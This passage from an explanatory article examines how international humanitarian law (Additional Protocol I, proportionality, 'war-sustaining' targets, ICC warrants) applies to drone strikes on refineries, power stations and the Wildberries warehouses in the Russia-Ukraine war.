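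Low prices push total casualties up, because they allow more strikes. Between 2024 and 2025, CSIS's count of damage reports more than doubled, while deaths from long-range weapons rose by 28 per cent, from 531 to 682, and injuries rose by 73 per cent. Deaths per damage report fell by almost half, from about 0.8 to about 0.4. Henry Sokolski, a nuclear weapons specialist, made a similar point about attacks on nuclear plants in an interview with the Strategic Studies Institute of the US Army War College. He expects forces with precise weapons to fire at more targets.

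Precision also changes the kind of harm civilians suffer. An accurate strike on a substation may kill nobody but leave a whole district without heat, so a death toll would leave out nearly everyone harmed.

### How the law decides what a drone may hit

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that both Russia and Ukraine have joined. Under the treaty, armies may attack only military objectives. Article 52 says an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

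An object's use is what it does now, and its purpose is what the enemy intends to do with it. W. Casey Biggerstaff, a law professor at West Point, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026) that an attacker can rely on a reasonable expectation about future use. If Ukraine disables the refineries that supply the Russian army, other refineries that could replace them may become lawful targets too.

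Many economic sites serve both soldiers and civilians. Lawyers call them "dual-use", but in law an object is either a military objective or a civilian one. A power station that makes an effective contribution to the army can be a military objective even if most of its customers are households. The expected harm to those households is considered at the next step, the proportionality assessment.

The proportionality rule forbids an attack that can be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian property that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Whether an attack breaks the rule depends on what a reasonable commander would have expected, not on how the attack turned out. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as choosing a different hour or a smaller warhead. Drones that can find a single processing unit in a refinery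 make more precautions feasible, so their operators have less excuse for hitting something else.

Indirect harm counts if the attacker could reasonably foresee it. Davit Khachatryan, an international lawyer, says in the Lieber Institute's *Where the Environment Sits* (2026) that planners in 1991 arguably could not have foreseen how the loss of Iraq's power grid would affect hospitals and sanitation. Planners today can't claim that such effects are unforeseeable. Very remote effects, such as one fire's contribution to climate change, still don't count.

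One rule bans environmental damage that is widespread, long-term and severe all at once, with "long-term" meaning decades. Khachatryan thinks refinery fires fall far below that threshold. The Red Cross also treats the environment as a civilian object, so excessive damage would be unlawful even if the environment recovered within a few years. Völkerrechtsblog likewise argues that foreseeable smoke and polluted rain should count in the proportionality test. This argument matters most for environmental damage that doesn't harm people, since smoke that makes people ill counts under any interpretation.

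Cheap drones expose a weakness in these rules. On the usual view, an attacker weighs civilian harm one attack at a time, but Biggerstaff notes that attackers may judge military advantage in light of the wider operation. An attacker who measures advantage across the whole campaign but harm strike by strike could argue that each of 423 attacks on a grid was proportionate, even if together they left a country freezing. Khachatryan reports growing support for adding up the harm across a campaign, but this isn't yet the accepted rule.

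### Industries that pay for a war

An export terminal may help fund an army without supplying it with fuel. The United States reads "military action" to include an enemy's capacity to sustain a war, and it bombed the Islamic State group's oil trucks and stores of cash on that basis. The Red Cross and most other states read the term more narrowly. They consider the link between exports and fighting too remote, because almost any business that pays tax could be said to sustain a war.

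The United States accepts that each extra step between an object and the fighting weakens the case for attacking it, and doesn't claim that everything that earns money is a target. Its position is narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. Biggerstaff would allow an attack if the attacker could trace the money from a particular site to military operations. He says this link is easier to prove when a state depends heavily on oil income, and cites a Ukrainian security chief's claim that oil extraction and refining account for about 90 per cent of Russia's defence budget.

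That figure doesn't establish the link, because money is interchangeable. If a terminal closes, Moscow can borrow, raise taxes or cut spending elsewhere and pay its soldiers as before. Russia's oil income was also much higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, despite the strikes, so it is hard to show that burning one terminal brings a "definite" advantage. The narrower view is stronger. The wider one would also help Russia justify attacks on Ukraine's grain ports, which earn foreign currency for a country at war.

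Most lawyers hold that frightening civilians or pushing a government towards talks does not count as a military advantage. Denial therefore fits the law much better than punishment does. A government can hope that striking a lawful target will also change the enemy's mind, but that hope doesn't make an unlawful target lawful.

### A refinery, a power station and a warehouse

A refinery that makes diesel or jet fuel for the Russian forces is almost certainly a military objective. After the attacks on Moscow's refinery, a UN humanitarian official implied that it was a civilian site. Ukraine's ambassador replied that a plant fuelling tanks and combat aircraft was not civilian. The ambassador had the stronger case if the plant did supply them. Straining military supply can be enough to make a refinery a lawful target, which weakens the best counterargument, that the army probably still gets all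 the diesel it needs. Most refinery attacks have killed few people, so many would probably pass the proportionality test even counting harm from the smoke.

A power station can also be a military objective if it supplies arms factories or military railways, which is how Moscow usually describes its targets. The season then matters a great deal, because disabling a plant in January might hurt the army about as much as in July, but the attacker can expect thousands of homes to freeze. After several winters of strikes, Russian planners could not claim that they didn't foresee this. Strikes on plants and pipes that only heat homes are even harder to justify, because these contribute so little to the fighting.

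Each side must follow the law even if the other breaks it. The summary of the UN human rights office's *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026) describes Ukraine's strikes in Belgorod as well as Russia's much larger campaign, then concludes that the winter's attacks on energy "appear to have violated fundamental principles" of the law.

The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials over Russia's first winter campaign against Ukrainian power stations and substations, from October 2022 to at least March 2023. In March 2024 its judges issued warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who had commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded its Black Sea Fleet. In June they added Sergei Shoigu, the defence minister during the attacks, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general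 staff. The warrants allege war crimes and a crime against humanity. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the attacks were aimed at civilian objects and that, even where a site might have been a military objective, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive.

"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a conviction requires. Russia rejects the court's authority, and the court can't try an absent suspect. The warrants still matter as a precedent because they treat the loss of electricity and heat as harm that can make a strike criminal. They don't cover the worse winter of 2025–26.

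A retail warehouse is normally a civilian object, and Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume so if they are in doubt. Zelensky said the Wildberries warehouses distributed navigation systems, drone components and other supplies for the Russian army, which the Kremlin denies. *Why Kyiv keeps attacking Russian retail giant Wildberries* (Loginov, 2026) cites an investigation by the outlet Vyorstka, which found that from May to August the Wildberries site offered tens of thousands of items with military or dual uses, and that these brought in hundreds of millions of roubles.

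Vyorstka's finding makes a flat denial hard to believe, but it doesn't settle whether the warehouses are lawful targets. Wildberries has a turnover of about 6 trillion roubles a year, or 2 trillion in four months, so even a billion roubles of such goods would be 0.05 per cent of its sales in that period. Civilians can buy dual-use goods too, and a website listing doesn't show which building held the item. A warehouse full of drone parts on their way to the front could be a lawful target. Ukraine would need evidence of such use for each building it hit, and would still have to weigh the lives of the workers inside and the property of small traders. A Russian trade association says the attacks have affected as many as 400,000 sellers.

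Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser in Zelensky's office, described other aims to Loginov, including hurting the company's state-owned creditors and sending a message to people close to Putin. These aims give reason to expect political pressure, but none of them makes a warehouse a military objective.
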